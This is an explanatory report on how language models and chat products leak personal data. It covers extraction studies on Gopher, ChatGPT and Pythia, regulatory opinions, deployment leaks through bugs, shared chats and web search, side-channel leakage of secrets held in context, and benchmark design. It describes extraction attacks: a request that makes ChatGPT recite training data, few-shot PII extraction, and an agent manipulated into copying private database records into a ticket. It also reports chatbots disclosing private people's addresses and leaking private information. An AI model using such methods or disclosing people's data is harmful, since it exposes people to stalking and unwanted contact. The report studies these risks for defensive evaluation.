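In December 2020, the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company had built it from private KakaoTalk messages that people had uploaded to its other apps, one of which analysed couples' messages for signs of affection. Users soon reported that Lee Luda's replies contained what looked like real names, home addresses and bank details. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot after about three weeks, amid further complaints about its hateful remarks on minorities.

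In April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission, the national regulator, ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $93,000). It found that the company had trained the chatbot on some 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The apps' privacy terms mentioned the development of new services, but the commission didn't accept this as consent to build a chatbot.

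The Lee Luda case shows personal data leakage and unlawful use of private messages, but not extraction. It probably isn't a case of memorisation, although people often cite it as one. According to the commission, the chatbot chose its replies from a store of about 100 million real messages by women in their twenties, so an address could have come straight from that store, whatever the model's weights contained.

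### DeepMind's chatbot (2022)

Perez and colleagues also tested whether the Gopher chatbot would give out personal data. They had another model write 100,000 questions asking for each kind of data, such as phone numbers. They then used software to pick out replies with data in the right format, and searched the training data for each item.

| | Replies containing one | Distinct items | In the training data | In the training data exactly once |
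|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 1,006 | 825 | 32 | Not given |
| Phone numbers | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 | 72 |
| Email addresses | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 | 130 |

Of the social security numbers the chatbot gave, 32 were in the training data. Of these, 31 looked fake, such as one with its digits in counting order. The last may have been real, but the researchers didn't confirm that it belonged to anyone. The other 793 were not in the training data, so the chatbot presumably invented them. It gave only one home address, which also seemed to be made up.

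Around 200 of the 479 phone numbers belonged to helplines, such as those for suicide prevention or poison control. The chatbot sometimes gave these correctly, especially if they occurred more than 1,000 times in the training data. If a number occurred fewer than 100 times, the chatbot almost always used it in the wrong context, for example as its own phone number. Some numbers that occurred only once were real mobile numbers, whose owners could have received calls from people trying to reach a chatbot.

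Some of the one-off matches may be coincidences, since the researchers didn't estimate how many to expect by chance. The chatbot was also a research system, a base model given written instructions and an example conversation, without the later training that commercial chat models receive.

### ChatGPT (2023)

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted training data from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. The model seemed safe at first, because when they prompted it with random snippets, which works on base models, only 0.02% of its output tokens were in copied runs of 50 tokens or more.

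The researchers then found an unusual kind of request that made the model stop answering the user and start writing text like that on raw web pages. The rate at which it copied training data rose about 150-fold, to roughly 3%. For $200 in usage fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The method didn't work on any other commercial model they tried. They reported it to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

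The researchers examined 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9%, or about 2,500, contained memorised personal data. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8% really did. The researchers counted names, birthdays, web addresses and social media handles as personal data, as well as phone numbers, emails and postal addresses. They report that dozens of people were affected, and do not describe finding any card or social security numbers.

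OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so Nasr and colleagues compared the outputs with nine terabytes of public web text. This comparison probably missed many matches. When they searched the web by hand for text from 494 outputs, they found matches for 150, whereas the nine terabytes had contained matches for only 70.

The researchers also tried ordinary prompting on text they knew the model had memorised. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. It completed 3.5% exactly and another 4% almost exactly. A tester who relied on this method would have missed more than 90% of these passages.

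A related model with less chat training completed 75% of the same passages exactly, so the chat training had made the memorised text harder to extract but hadn't removed it.

### Why one model invented numbers and the other recited real ones

At most 17% of the phone numbers and email addresses produced by DeepMind's chatbot were in its training data, compared with 85.8% of the apparent personal data produced by ChatGPT. Most of this difference probably comes from how the researchers got the models to produce the data.

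DeepMind's chatbot was asked for a phone number. The request makes the format of a phone number very probable but doesn't identify a particular document, so at each position the probability is spread across many possible digits, and sampling picks one. ChatGPT had started reciting a web page. The text it had already produced identified the page, so when it reached somebody's signature, the memorised digits were the most probable continuation.

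If a model has a 10% chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit number right, its chance of reproducing the whole number is one in ten billion. If its chance for each digit is 99%, it reproduces the whole number about 90% of the time.

Makhlouf and colleagues found a similar effect within a single model. Pythia-1.4B produced about 15 times as many real email addresses when prompted with blank email headers as when prompted with sentences that led up to a contact detail. The blank headers resemble the start of the model's training documents.

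The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, and the real gap is probably smaller than it looks. DeepMind counted distinct phone numbers and email addresses, while Nasr and colleagues counted outputs and included names and web addresses, which are easier to match by chance.

The explanation suggests that a model asked for a particular person's number is likely to invent one. Text it recites from its training data is more likely to contain real details, but they may belong to someone the user has never heard of.

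### Studies from 2024 to 2026

Recent studies have mostly looked for email addresses and phone numbers, using models whose training data is public so that researchers can check each result against it.

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested whether Pythia models would reproduce 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) from their training data. They prompted the models with the text that preceded each item in that data. The model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly (about 66), and the one with 160 million reproduced 2.7% (13).

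Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 1,843 (2.1%) of the Enron email addresses and 1,091 (4.0%) of the phone numbers across all seven models, without targeting anyone in particular. When prompted with the first twelve words of real emails, GPT-J produced an average of 180 real phone numbers per 5,000 prompts, more than twice as many as with blank headers. The average for email addresses rose by only about a tenth, to 413.

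Tests that allow only one attempt to extract each person's data underestimate what a persistent attacker could get. *PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) found that repeated and varied queries raised extraction rates from base models up to fivefold. Models given further training leaked more than base models.

Nakka and colleagues also corrected a flaw in a widely used test set of 3,333 people from the Enron emails. These people share only 404 email domains, and almost 45% of them use one of the 30 most common. A model that knows a company's domain can often work out an employee's address from the name. The researchers kept one person per domain and dropped unclear names, which left 372 people.

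In *Effective PII Extraction from LLMs through Augmented Few-Shot Learning*, Cheng, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested closed models as well as open ones. Their method shows the model a few well-chosen examples, without needing to train it further or bypass its safeguards. When they didn't target a particular person, up to 48.9% of attempts produced authentic personal data, at a cost of 1.2 cents per item.

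This is the best sign that the problem isn't confined to old open models. But the 48.9% measures how often the data was authentic, and authentic data isn't necessarily memorised. The models also date from before August 2025.

### Extraction in another language

A model can output personal data it learned in English even when prompted in another language. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) translated English web passages that preceded 9,005 Twitter handles, 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers into French, Italian, Spanish and German. They then prompted seven open models with the translations. A web search for 200 translated passages of each kind found none online, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them.

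The table shows the results for three of the models. GPT-J trained mainly on English, and the other two on many languages.

| | GPT-J 6B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recovered with the English text** | | | |
| Twitter handles | 11.3% | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| Email addresses | 15.5% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Phone numbers | 16.5% | 9.5% | 12.9% |
| **Recovered with the Spanish text, as a share of the English result** | | | |
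| Twitter handles | 43.5% | 74.5% | 89.1% |
| Email addresses | 14.9% | 69.2% | 56.8% |
| Phone numbers | 4.2% | 21.4% | 28.6% |

Phone numbers leaked most in five of the seven models tested by Nazare and colleagues, measured as a share of the items tested in English. The paper says that handles leak at far higher rates than email addresses, and email addresses more than phone numbers. That order matches the raw counts, but the study tested three times as many handles as phone numbers.

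Translation reduced extraction much less for the multilingual models than for GPT-J. The highest figure was for Italian, in which Llama 3.2 3B output 91.4% as many handles as in English. The researchers conclude that these models represent the same content similarly in different languages, and found supporting evidence in the models' internal activity.

Guessing may explain part of this result. Names remain in the translated text, and a handle often resembles its owner's name, so a model could guess some handles without having memorised them. This would fit with handles transferring best and phone numbers worst. Qwen's and Llama's developers also haven't confirmed that these passages were in the models' training data.

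Changing the wording reduced leaks much more than careful translation did. The models gave out only about a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses when the English passages were paraphrased, and about a tenth as many when they were paraphrased in another language. A user who doesn't have the original text would therefore recover far less than the table suggests. But a developer who checks for leaks only in English could miss some in other languages.

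### Has a current chat model given out a real card number?

No publicly verified case shows a real card number or social security number coming from the weights of a current commercial chat model. The nearest cases are the three numbers from the small Enron models and the one possibly real social security number from DeepMind's research chatbot.

Such cases are probably rare. Models mainly memorise text that they see many times, and people seldom post a card number on dozens of web pages. Many developers also try to filter sensitive personal data out of the training text.

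The lack of a verified case is still only weak evidence that it can't happen. Recent studies mostly didn't look for these numbers. An outsider who found one would struggle to verify it, because a valid format proves little, the training data is usually secret, and testing a stranger's card would be a crime.

The risk is probably higher for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records. These records resemble the data in the Enron experiment more than a web crawl, because they are a small collection of text in which the same private numbers may recur.

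### Are models databases of personal data?

In *LLMs Are Not Databases* (2026), the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US think tank, argues that the whole debate rests on a bad analogy between language models and databases. It says that a model's weights encode statistical relationships between words, not records about people. It adds that verbatim copying is rare, mostly affects text that occurs many times in the training data, and usually takes special prompts. ICLE warns that rules written for databases would discourage useful technology to prevent marginal harms.

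ICLE also argues that such rules would fit poorly with US law. Federal privacy laws cover particular organisations, such as hospitals, lenders and video services, and generally apply when those organisations misuse, disclose or fail to protect identifiable information. ICLE finds that neither these laws nor California's broader privacy act treats a model's weights as personal data in themselves.

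Most of the contact details that DeepMind's chatbot produced were invented, so counting them as leaks would have greatly overstated how much personal data leaked. Makhlouf and colleagues rarely recovered email addresses that appeared only a few times in the training data.

But several of ICLE's claims about the research are wrong or misleading:

- ICLE puts the extraction rate in the GPT-2 study at about 0.1%, which is 604 divided by 600,000. The researchers checked only 1,800 of those passages, so nobody knows how many of the other 598,200 contained memorised text. The 34% rate among the checked passages isn't a fair estimate either, because the researchers had picked them as likely cases.
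- It states that chat models produce memorised text at rates well below 1% even under special attacks. The study it cites found roughly 3% for ChatGPT.
- It claims that random prompting produces little or no copied text. In the GPT-2 study, 331 of the 604 memorised passages came from the model writing with no prompt at all.

Low extraction rates don't measure the harm to the people whose data is extracted. ICLE suggests that people with a large online presence are most at risk, which is probably right on average. But DeepMind's chatbot gave out real mobile numbers that appeared only once in its training data.

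In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, held that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

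In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken a different position, arguing, much like ICLE, that language models don't store personal data and that people's rights concern the models' inputs and outputs.

The board's test fits the evidence better than either simple answer because it depends on what people can extract from a model rather than how the weights are organised. The Pythia models and GPT-J would probably fail it, since anyone can download them and query them without limit. The ChatGPT model of 2023 would also have had trouble passing, because $200 was enough to extract personal data from it. Published studies don't establish whether current commercial models would pass. A developer that tested only its chat model with ordinary prompts could get a result like the 3.5% for ChatGPT and wrongly conclude that little personal data remained.

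If a model is classified as containing personal data, the people concerned may have a right to have that data erased or corrected in the model itself, not just blocked in replies. ICLE has a stronger argument here, because current methods for removing specific information from a trained model are immature and can make the model worse. This makes the right hard to honour, but it doesn't show that the model contains no personal data.

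## How do deployed systems leak data they never memorised?

A chat product stores conversations, searches the web and reads users' files, so it can give out personal data that its model never memorised. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) divide privacy incidents involving language models into five types, only one of which involves memorised training data. They also had a model classify 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences. Of these, 48.4% dealt with training data and 43.6% with exposed chats. Only 8% dealt with leaks from context, inferred traits or information gathered from the web.

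Counting papers can't show which type does the most harm. Mireshghallah and Li also go too far in dismissing the risk from text that appears only a few times in a model's training data, since DeepMind's chatbot output real mobile numbers that appeared there once. But some of the incidents below exposed data about far more people than any published extraction study did.

### Software faults

In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These details were the subscriber's name, email address and payment address, and the card's type, expiry date and last four digits. The bug did not expose full card numbers.

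The 1.2% is the share of subscribers whose details could have appeared on someone else's screen. Another subscriber could see them only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or a particular account page during those hours. OpenAI believes that very few people had their details seen this way.

ChatGPT's servers kept account information in a cache and reused the same connections to it for many users. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the requested data stayed in the connection and the next user's request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the data was of the expected type, the page displayed it as if it belonged to that user. OpenAI fixed the bug and added a check that cached data matches the person requesting it.

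The language model played no part in this fault, so no test of the model could have found it. The application's operator can test for such faults by sending many simultaneous requests from dummy accounts and checking whether any account receives another's data. Outsiders can usually only report what they happen to see, and a developer that only supplies the model has no access to the faulty software.

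### Shared and badly stored chats

Many chatbots have a "share" button that turns a conversation into a web page. Users may intend the page for one friend, but search engines can list it. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reports that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, including medical questions and at least one password. Users had received no warning from Grok that this could happen.

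ChatGPT warned users before making their shared chats searchable. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) explains that users had to tick a box before search engines could find a shared chat. Google still indexed more than 4,500 conversations, some highly personal, and OpenAI removed the option because it made accidental sharing too easy.

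The same problem affected Claude a year later. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports that at least 200 conversations appeared in search results in July 2026. Anthropic replied that users choose what to share and that nobody can guess the links. But users had been told only that "anyone with the link" could view a chat, with no clear mention of search engines. By the time Anthropic blocked the indexing, people had already saved many of the chats.

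Anyone can test for this by sharing a dummy chat and checking later whether search engines list it.

Chats can also leak from storage. In October 2026, researchers at the security site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, an intermediary that gives customers access to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had left 17.6 million files open to the public. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) describes more than 144,000 chat logs among the files, some with dates of birth and home addresses that users had probably typed in. Several logs came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer service chatbot, and its customers may never have heard of 302.ai.

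302.ai took the data offline after the researchers got in touch. They found no evidence that anyone malicious had accessed it. The fault was in 302.ai's storage, so it isn't evidence of a breach at the companies that make the models.

A similar fault in Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' messages to other companies' models, affected many more people. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that an independent researcher could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He then scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*.

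Outsiders can therefore find badly protected storage on a large scale, but their tests can intrude on people's privacy, as when the researcher extracted a million messages to analyse them. Operators can check their own storage without this problem, but they may miss faults at their suppliers. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports that a security incident at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, exposed some chats from the note-taking service Notion.

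### Web search

A chatbot that can search the web may find someone's address when a user asks for it. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the technology site Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, and Grok returned the correct current home address for at least ten of them. The addresses were up to date, which suggests that Grok looked them up, since a memorised address would date from before the model's training. Sherman connects such disclosures to data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal details.

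Search can also turn up details that few people would have found by hand. In an example from Mireshghallah and Li, ChatGPT's deep research mode, which reads many web pages to answer one question, found the name of somebody's cat in a comment in a page's code. This matters because pets' names are often the answers to security questions for resetting passwords.

The source of leaked personal data isn't always clear. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) describes a case in which the address and phone number were both out of date, so they could have come from an old web page or from the model's weights.

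In another case, Gemini and ChatGPT gave a Spanish engineer's personal phone number as the number of pharmacies and other businesses. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that at least eight people contacted him by mistake in three months. The answers were false, but it is debatable whether they also leaked personal data, because these people got a working private number without learning whose it was.

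Outsiders can test for leaks through search as Futurism did, preferably with volunteers' names. The operator can also find the cause by checking which pages the system fetched and repeating the question with search switched off. A developer that tests the model only without search will miss these leaks.

### The model's context

An assistant may have a user's calendar, health records and passwords in its context. Mireshghallah and Li describe a case in which an AI agent had full access to a company's database, and a malicious user tricked it into copying private data into a support ticket. A filter that looks for private data in the output might have stopped the leak.

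Such a filter can't stop every leak. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put random numbers into the context of eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and told the models never to reveal them. None revealed a number in 160 direct requests. The researchers then gave the models ordinary, unrelated tasks and trained a separate program, a decoder, to guess the secret number from the replies. They trained the decoder on replies written with secrets they had chosen themselves in the context, then tested it on new secrets.

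The decoder recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It got 82% of four-digit secrets exactly right for Opus and 44% for Gemini, compared with 0.01% for guessing. The 82% is the best result for any model and comes from the most revealing set-up. Tasks that called for numbers leaked the most, while open-ended writing leaked almost nothing. The researchers found no leakage above chance from Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano for secrets of four or more digits.

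They think that the leak comes from suppression, the tendency of a model to avoid a number it has to protect:

$$\text{suppression} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}}$$

Here N is the number of digits, and P(secret) is how often the secret appears among the N-digit numbers the model writes. A two-digit number should appear 1% of the time by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 had a suppression of 0.63, so it wrote the secret only about 0.37% of the time. Over many replies, such a gap can reveal the number.

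The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. The decoder couldn't recover numbers in the same context if the model hadn't been told to protect them. Models that suppressed more also tended to leak more, but this correlation mainly reflects the difference between leaky and resistant models. GPT-5.4 suppressed slightly more than Opus but leaked less.

The attacker must know the secret's length and which model the system uses, and must query that model beforehand. The operator must also have told the model which value to protect, since a general instruction to be discreet gave the decoder no usable signal. The results therefore don't show that anyone can read a user's files from an assistant's replies. The researchers also recovered full social security numbers from a test assistant by actively manipulating it.

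Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*. They recovered 24 of 50 four-digit PINs exactly from about 20 unrelated outputs each, after discarding every output that contained the PIN or a close variant. Their method requires the model's weights, and it recovered only one of six PINs from a second model and none of six from a third.

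The two studies differ on whether stricter instructions help. Fairoze and colleagues found that the decoder got 5% of digits right on Opus after a terse secrecy instruction and 64% after a long, emphatic one. When Bhardwaj and colleagues told Qwen to act as if there were no password, their accuracy at identifying which of five conditions applied from a single output fell from 79% to 50% (chance is 20%). Telling a model to ignore a value may work better than stressing that the value is secret, but the studies used different models and attacks, so this is uncertain.

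Fairoze and colleagues also tested whether Opus's replies reveal which facts about a user, such as a health condition, are in the context. A language model that looked for mentions of these facts in the replies found 8% of them, with a false alarm rate of 2.4%. A classifier trained on Opus's replies found 14% at the same false alarm rate. The improvement is modest and comes from a single user profile, but it suggests that facts can influence a reply without being mentioned in it.

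Developers can run such tests before release, and outsiders can run them on any model they can query. Only the operator knows what is in a particular assistant's context, so the operator is best placed to plant dummy secrets there and check whether they appear in the output.

### Inference

A model can also work out personal traits that nobody has disclosed, as when it inferred the colleague's multiple sclerosis from her messages. Mireshghallah and Li cite a 2024 study by Staab and colleagues in which language models inferred traits such as people's location and occupation from ordinary text. In April 2025, ChatGPT users uploaded photos of dimly lit bars and street corners, and the o3 and o4-mini models often identified the place correctly. This was a social media trend rather than an experiment, so it gives no error rate.

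Developers and outsiders can test whether a model infers personal traits by giving it material from volunteers whose traits they already know. They should also compare the model's accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. The operator can see what real users ask but rarely knows whether an inferred trait is true.

### When is a disclosure wrong?

Personal data leakage, as defined here, depends on whether the recipient was entitled to the information. Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, gives a way to decide this. It holds that a disclosure is wrong when it breaks the norms under which someone shared the data. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, apply the theory to language models. They list five features of a disclosure:

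- the person whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the recipient may have it or pass it on

Changing any one of these can make an acceptable disclosure wrong. For example, Bob texts a support line during a mental health crisis. The counsellor may tell the emergency services if Bob is in danger, but may not tell his employer.

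A test that only searches for matching strings can't make this distinction. It raises false alarms, for example when a clinic's assistant gives a patient's phone number to her nurse. It also misses secrets that have no fixed format. In another example from Brown and colleagues, Alice tells Bob about her divorce and he discusses it with Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages would still leave her secret in Bob's messages.

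Contextual integrity also explains why leaks of public information can do harm. A chatbot can give a person's address and phone number to anyone in the world, along with whatever else it finds about them. Phone books once listed these details for nearly everyone, as Gizmodo points out, but each book served one city.

*Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a woman who shared a video of herself singing with her daughter. Meta AI then began prompting her to look into information about her family. A search for leaked secrets might find none here, but people who post a family video hardly expect an AI to respond by suggesting they look into their children.

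The theory is harder to apply than a string search because norms differ between people and change over time. Gizmodo notes that many people now consider the contents of an old phone book intimate. Models have also done poorly at following these norms. Mireshghallah and Li cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, though both models are now old.

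An operator usually knows which of its staff may see which records, so it can write test cases with a definite right answer. A model's developer has to invent scenarios and ask people to judge them, and the judges may disagree. Outsiders can also test invented scenarios this way, but they often can't tell whether a real recipient was entitled to the data.

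## Why do these harms need separate tests?

Hallucination, plagiarism and personal data leakage need separate tests because each test compares a reply with different material. A match that helps a reply pass one test can make it fail another. For example, a reply that gives a woman's real mobile number passes a fact-check but fails a leakage test.

### What the tester compares the reply with

- **Hallucination:** the tester compares the reply with the facts, or with the document the model was told to use. A match is a pass.
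- **Plagiarism:** the tester compares the reply with earlier works, then looks for a credit. A close match without a credit is a failure.
- **Personal data leakage:** the tester compares the reply with records about people, then asks who may see them. A match is a failure if the recipient wasn't entitled to the information.

A model can get a perfect score on a fact-checking test by copying every sentence from an accurate encyclopedia, or on a plagiarism test by inventing everything it writes.

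Some of the reference material is also harder to get. A tester can settle many factual questions with encyclopedias and official websites. Testing for plagiarism requires as much earlier writing as possible, and testing for leakage requires people's real private details, which most testers have no right to hold. A fact-checker who came across the woman's number would probably find no public record of it and mark it as unverifiable, so the leak would go unrecorded.

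A leakage test also has to record who is asking, which most factual benchmarks have no reason to do.

### Six replies and three tests

The table shows the results of applying the three tests to six hypothetical replies. In each case, the reply presents its content as fact, the user is a stranger to anyone the reply mentions, and the tester has all the reference material needed.

| Reply | Hallucination test | Plagiarism test | Leakage test |
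|---|---|---|---|
| An invented court case | Fails: no such case exists | Passes | Passes |
| A true paragraph copied without credit | Passes | Fails: the author gets no credit | Passes |
| A real person's correct phone number | Passes | Passes: a phone number is nobody's writing | Fails: the user had no right to it |
| An invented social security number attached to a real name | Fails: the number isn't hers | Passes | Passes: it discloses nothing true about her |
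| A false passage copied without credit | Fails: the claim is untrue | Fails: the author gets no credit | Passes |
| A genuine quotation with an invented source | Fails: the attribution is untrue | Fails: the real author gets no credit | Passes |

The hallucination test catches four of the six replies, the plagiarism test three and the leakage test one. Any two of the tests together still miss at least one reply. The hallucination and plagiarism tests miss the phone number, and the hallucination and leakage tests miss the true paragraph. The plagiarism and leakage tests miss both the court case and the invented social security number.

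The leakage test catches only one reply because of how the examples were chosen, so the low count doesn't mean it's the least useful test. That reply may also do the most harm, for example if the stranger is a stalker.

Two of the replies each fail two tests, and fixing one fault would leave the other. For example, adding the author's name to a copied passage doesn't correct a false claim in it. A tester who stops at the first failure would miss the second.

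*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* describes a similar combination in scientific writing. A model can reproduce the substance of earlier work without citing it, then invent references when the user asks for them. A fact-checker would find the invented references, but if the user just deleted them, the text would pass the next fact-check and still be plagiarism.

A single reply can fail all three tests. Suppose a model copies a blog post that falsely accuses a man of fraud and gives his real home address. The accusation is a hallucination, the copied wording is plagiarism if the blogger gets no credit, and the address is a leak.

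### Why the tests need different prompts

Even a tester with all three kinds of reference material could miss one of the harms by asking the wrong questions.

Ordinary questions are a good way to find factual errors because the errors are common. If 5% of a model's replies contain a false statement, a sample of 100 replies has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of these. A sample of 10,000 would include about 500 and give the error rate to within about half a percentage point. The voting test in October 2026 used this approach, with questions that people commonly type into Google.

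Leaks of memorised personal data are much rarer in ordinary use. If one reply in a million contains a leak, a sample of 10,000 replies has about a 1% chance of including one. The tester will almost certainly find no leaks, even if the model has memorised thousands of phone numbers.

A clean result does set an upper limit on the leak rate. If each reply leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no leaks in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

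$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no leaks in 10,000 replies, the upper bound on the leak rate is about 3 in 10,000. For a service that sends a billion replies a day, a rate at that bound would mean about 300,000 leaks a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million replies without a leak.

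This calculation assumes that the detector finds every leak. If it finds only half of them, the bound doubles to about 600 per million. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles ordinary use, so it doesn't cover people who are trying to extract data. Everyday questions hardly ever contain the text that came before somebody's phone number in the training data, or anything like the unusual request that made ChatGPT reproduce its training data in 2023.

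A targeted test deals with this problem by starting from the training data. Suppose the tester picks 10,000 phone numbers at random from that data and gives the model the text that precedes each one. If the model completes none of them, the same formula gives a bound of 3 in 10,000, now as a share of phone numbers rather than replies. If the training data contain ten million phone numbers, the model could still reproduce up to 3,000 of them when prompted this way.

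The two results cannot replace each other because they measure different risks. The sample of everyday replies puts an upper limit on how often ordinary users see a leak, while the targeted test puts one on how many people's numbers someone could extract with a particular method. A developer who reported the targeted rate as the risk in an average conversation would greatly overstate that risk.

Targeted tests can also miss memorised text. Satvaty and colleagues note that a finite number of sampled replies might not reveal everything a model has memorised, so each target needs several attempts.

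The choice of targets matters too. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) divided the text that Pythia models had memorised into three groups. Recited text occurred at least six times in the training data. Reconstructed text followed a simple pattern, such as rising numbers, so a model could produce it by continuing the pattern rather than recalling the text. Recollected text was everything else, which the models had memorised although it was rare.

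Recollected text made up 4.49% of what the smallest model had memorised and 11.34% of what the largest had. A memorised phone number that appears on two web pages would count as recollected, while a bestseller quoted all over the web would count as recited. A test built only from famous passages would therefore miss a larger share of what larger models memorise. Much of the recollected text was legal or religious, so these percentages don't measure how much personal data the models memorised.

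Plagiarism falls between the other two harms because a test for it needs both everyday writing tasks, which bring out short copied phrases, and prompts aimed at particular works.

### The case for testing them together

These harms need separate tests even though they share a cause, memorisation, which is the best argument for testing them together. A developer who measures only factual errors could reduce them by making the model memorise more, without noticing that it also copies more.

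There is some evidence that more accurate models are more likely to copy long passages word for word. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern across 30 models, though such copying was fairly uncommon. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was one of the three models that copied most, yet it scored 62.0% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while the next best model scored 36.2%. These models are now outdated, but the pattern is what one would expect if memorisation improves some factual answers.

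Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, argue for a holistic approach because they found that changing one aspect of a model's behaviour often affects others. For example, some models had become so cautious that they were less helpful even with harmless questions.

Testing everything in one project also makes models easier to compare. Liang and colleagues found that before they built the HELM benchmark, developers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of the benchmark's main tasks. The papers that introduced two well-known models, from Google and Anthropic, had no test in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0% and tested every model under the same conditions. If three teams each tested a different version of a chat model, nobody could tell whether a low error rate and a high copying rate belonged to the same system.

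These are good reasons to run all three tests on the same model and publish the results together. They don't justify using one test for all three harms, because a common cause can produce failures that look nothing alike. *Hubble* (2025) illustrates this with a family of models trained for research on memorisation. The training data included biographies, copyrighted passages and questions from standard tests, all added on purpose. The cause was the same in each case, but the researchers still measured it differently:

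- For biographies, they checked whether a model could continue the text correctly.
- For copyrighted passages, they measured how well it predicted the text, and also whether it could reproduce it.
- For test questions, they compared several ways of asking them.

Even so, they describe their basic tests as giving only a lower limit on what the models had memorised.

Prashanth and colleagues say that research on copyright and on privacy has led to different and sometimes contradictory ideas of memorisation. For example, a leaked phone number is too short to count as memorised in most copyright tests.

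### Do combined benchmarks merge the scores?

Several well-known benchmarks cover more than one of these harms. It matters whether they combine the measurements or only publish them in the same report.

HELM reports most results separately. It measures up to seven properties, including accuracy and toxicity, on 16 main tasks, and adds separate tests for particular skills and risks. One of these covers memorised and copyrighted text, using prompts from 1,000 randomly chosen books, 20 bestsellers and 2,000 functions from the source code of the Linux operating system. For each prompt, the researchers measured exact and near-exact copying. They took only one completion per prompt to save money, and warn that the test may therefore be too weak to find the worst cases. They also list personal data among the risks that HELM didn't yet cover.

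*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in eight categories, including toxicity, fairness and privacy. The benchmark used about 536,000 prompts per model, with a separate set for each category. Of the 106,150 privacy prompts, 88,950 were attempts to get email addresses from the Enron collection. Everyday questions can't replace this kind of targeted leakage test.

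DecodingTrust has no category for copying or for hallucination. The nearest thing to a hallucination test is a set of questions about events after the models' training, which counts towards a score for robustness. The formula is

$$\text{reliability} = RR + (1-RR)\times \text{accuracy}$$

where RR is the share of questions that the model refuses to answer and accuracy is measured on the rest. A model that refuses everything scores 100%. A small Llama 2 chat model scored 99.8%, above GPT-4's 95.6%, probably because it refused nearly every question. The robustness score then averages this figure with three others, such as accuracy on text in unusual styles, so a reader who sees only that score learns almost nothing about invented facts.

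TrustLLM names eight aspects of trustworthiness and tests six of them as separate categories: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It leaves out transparency and accountability because they are hard to measure. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024) reports that TrustLLM tested 16 models and measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA and HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark.

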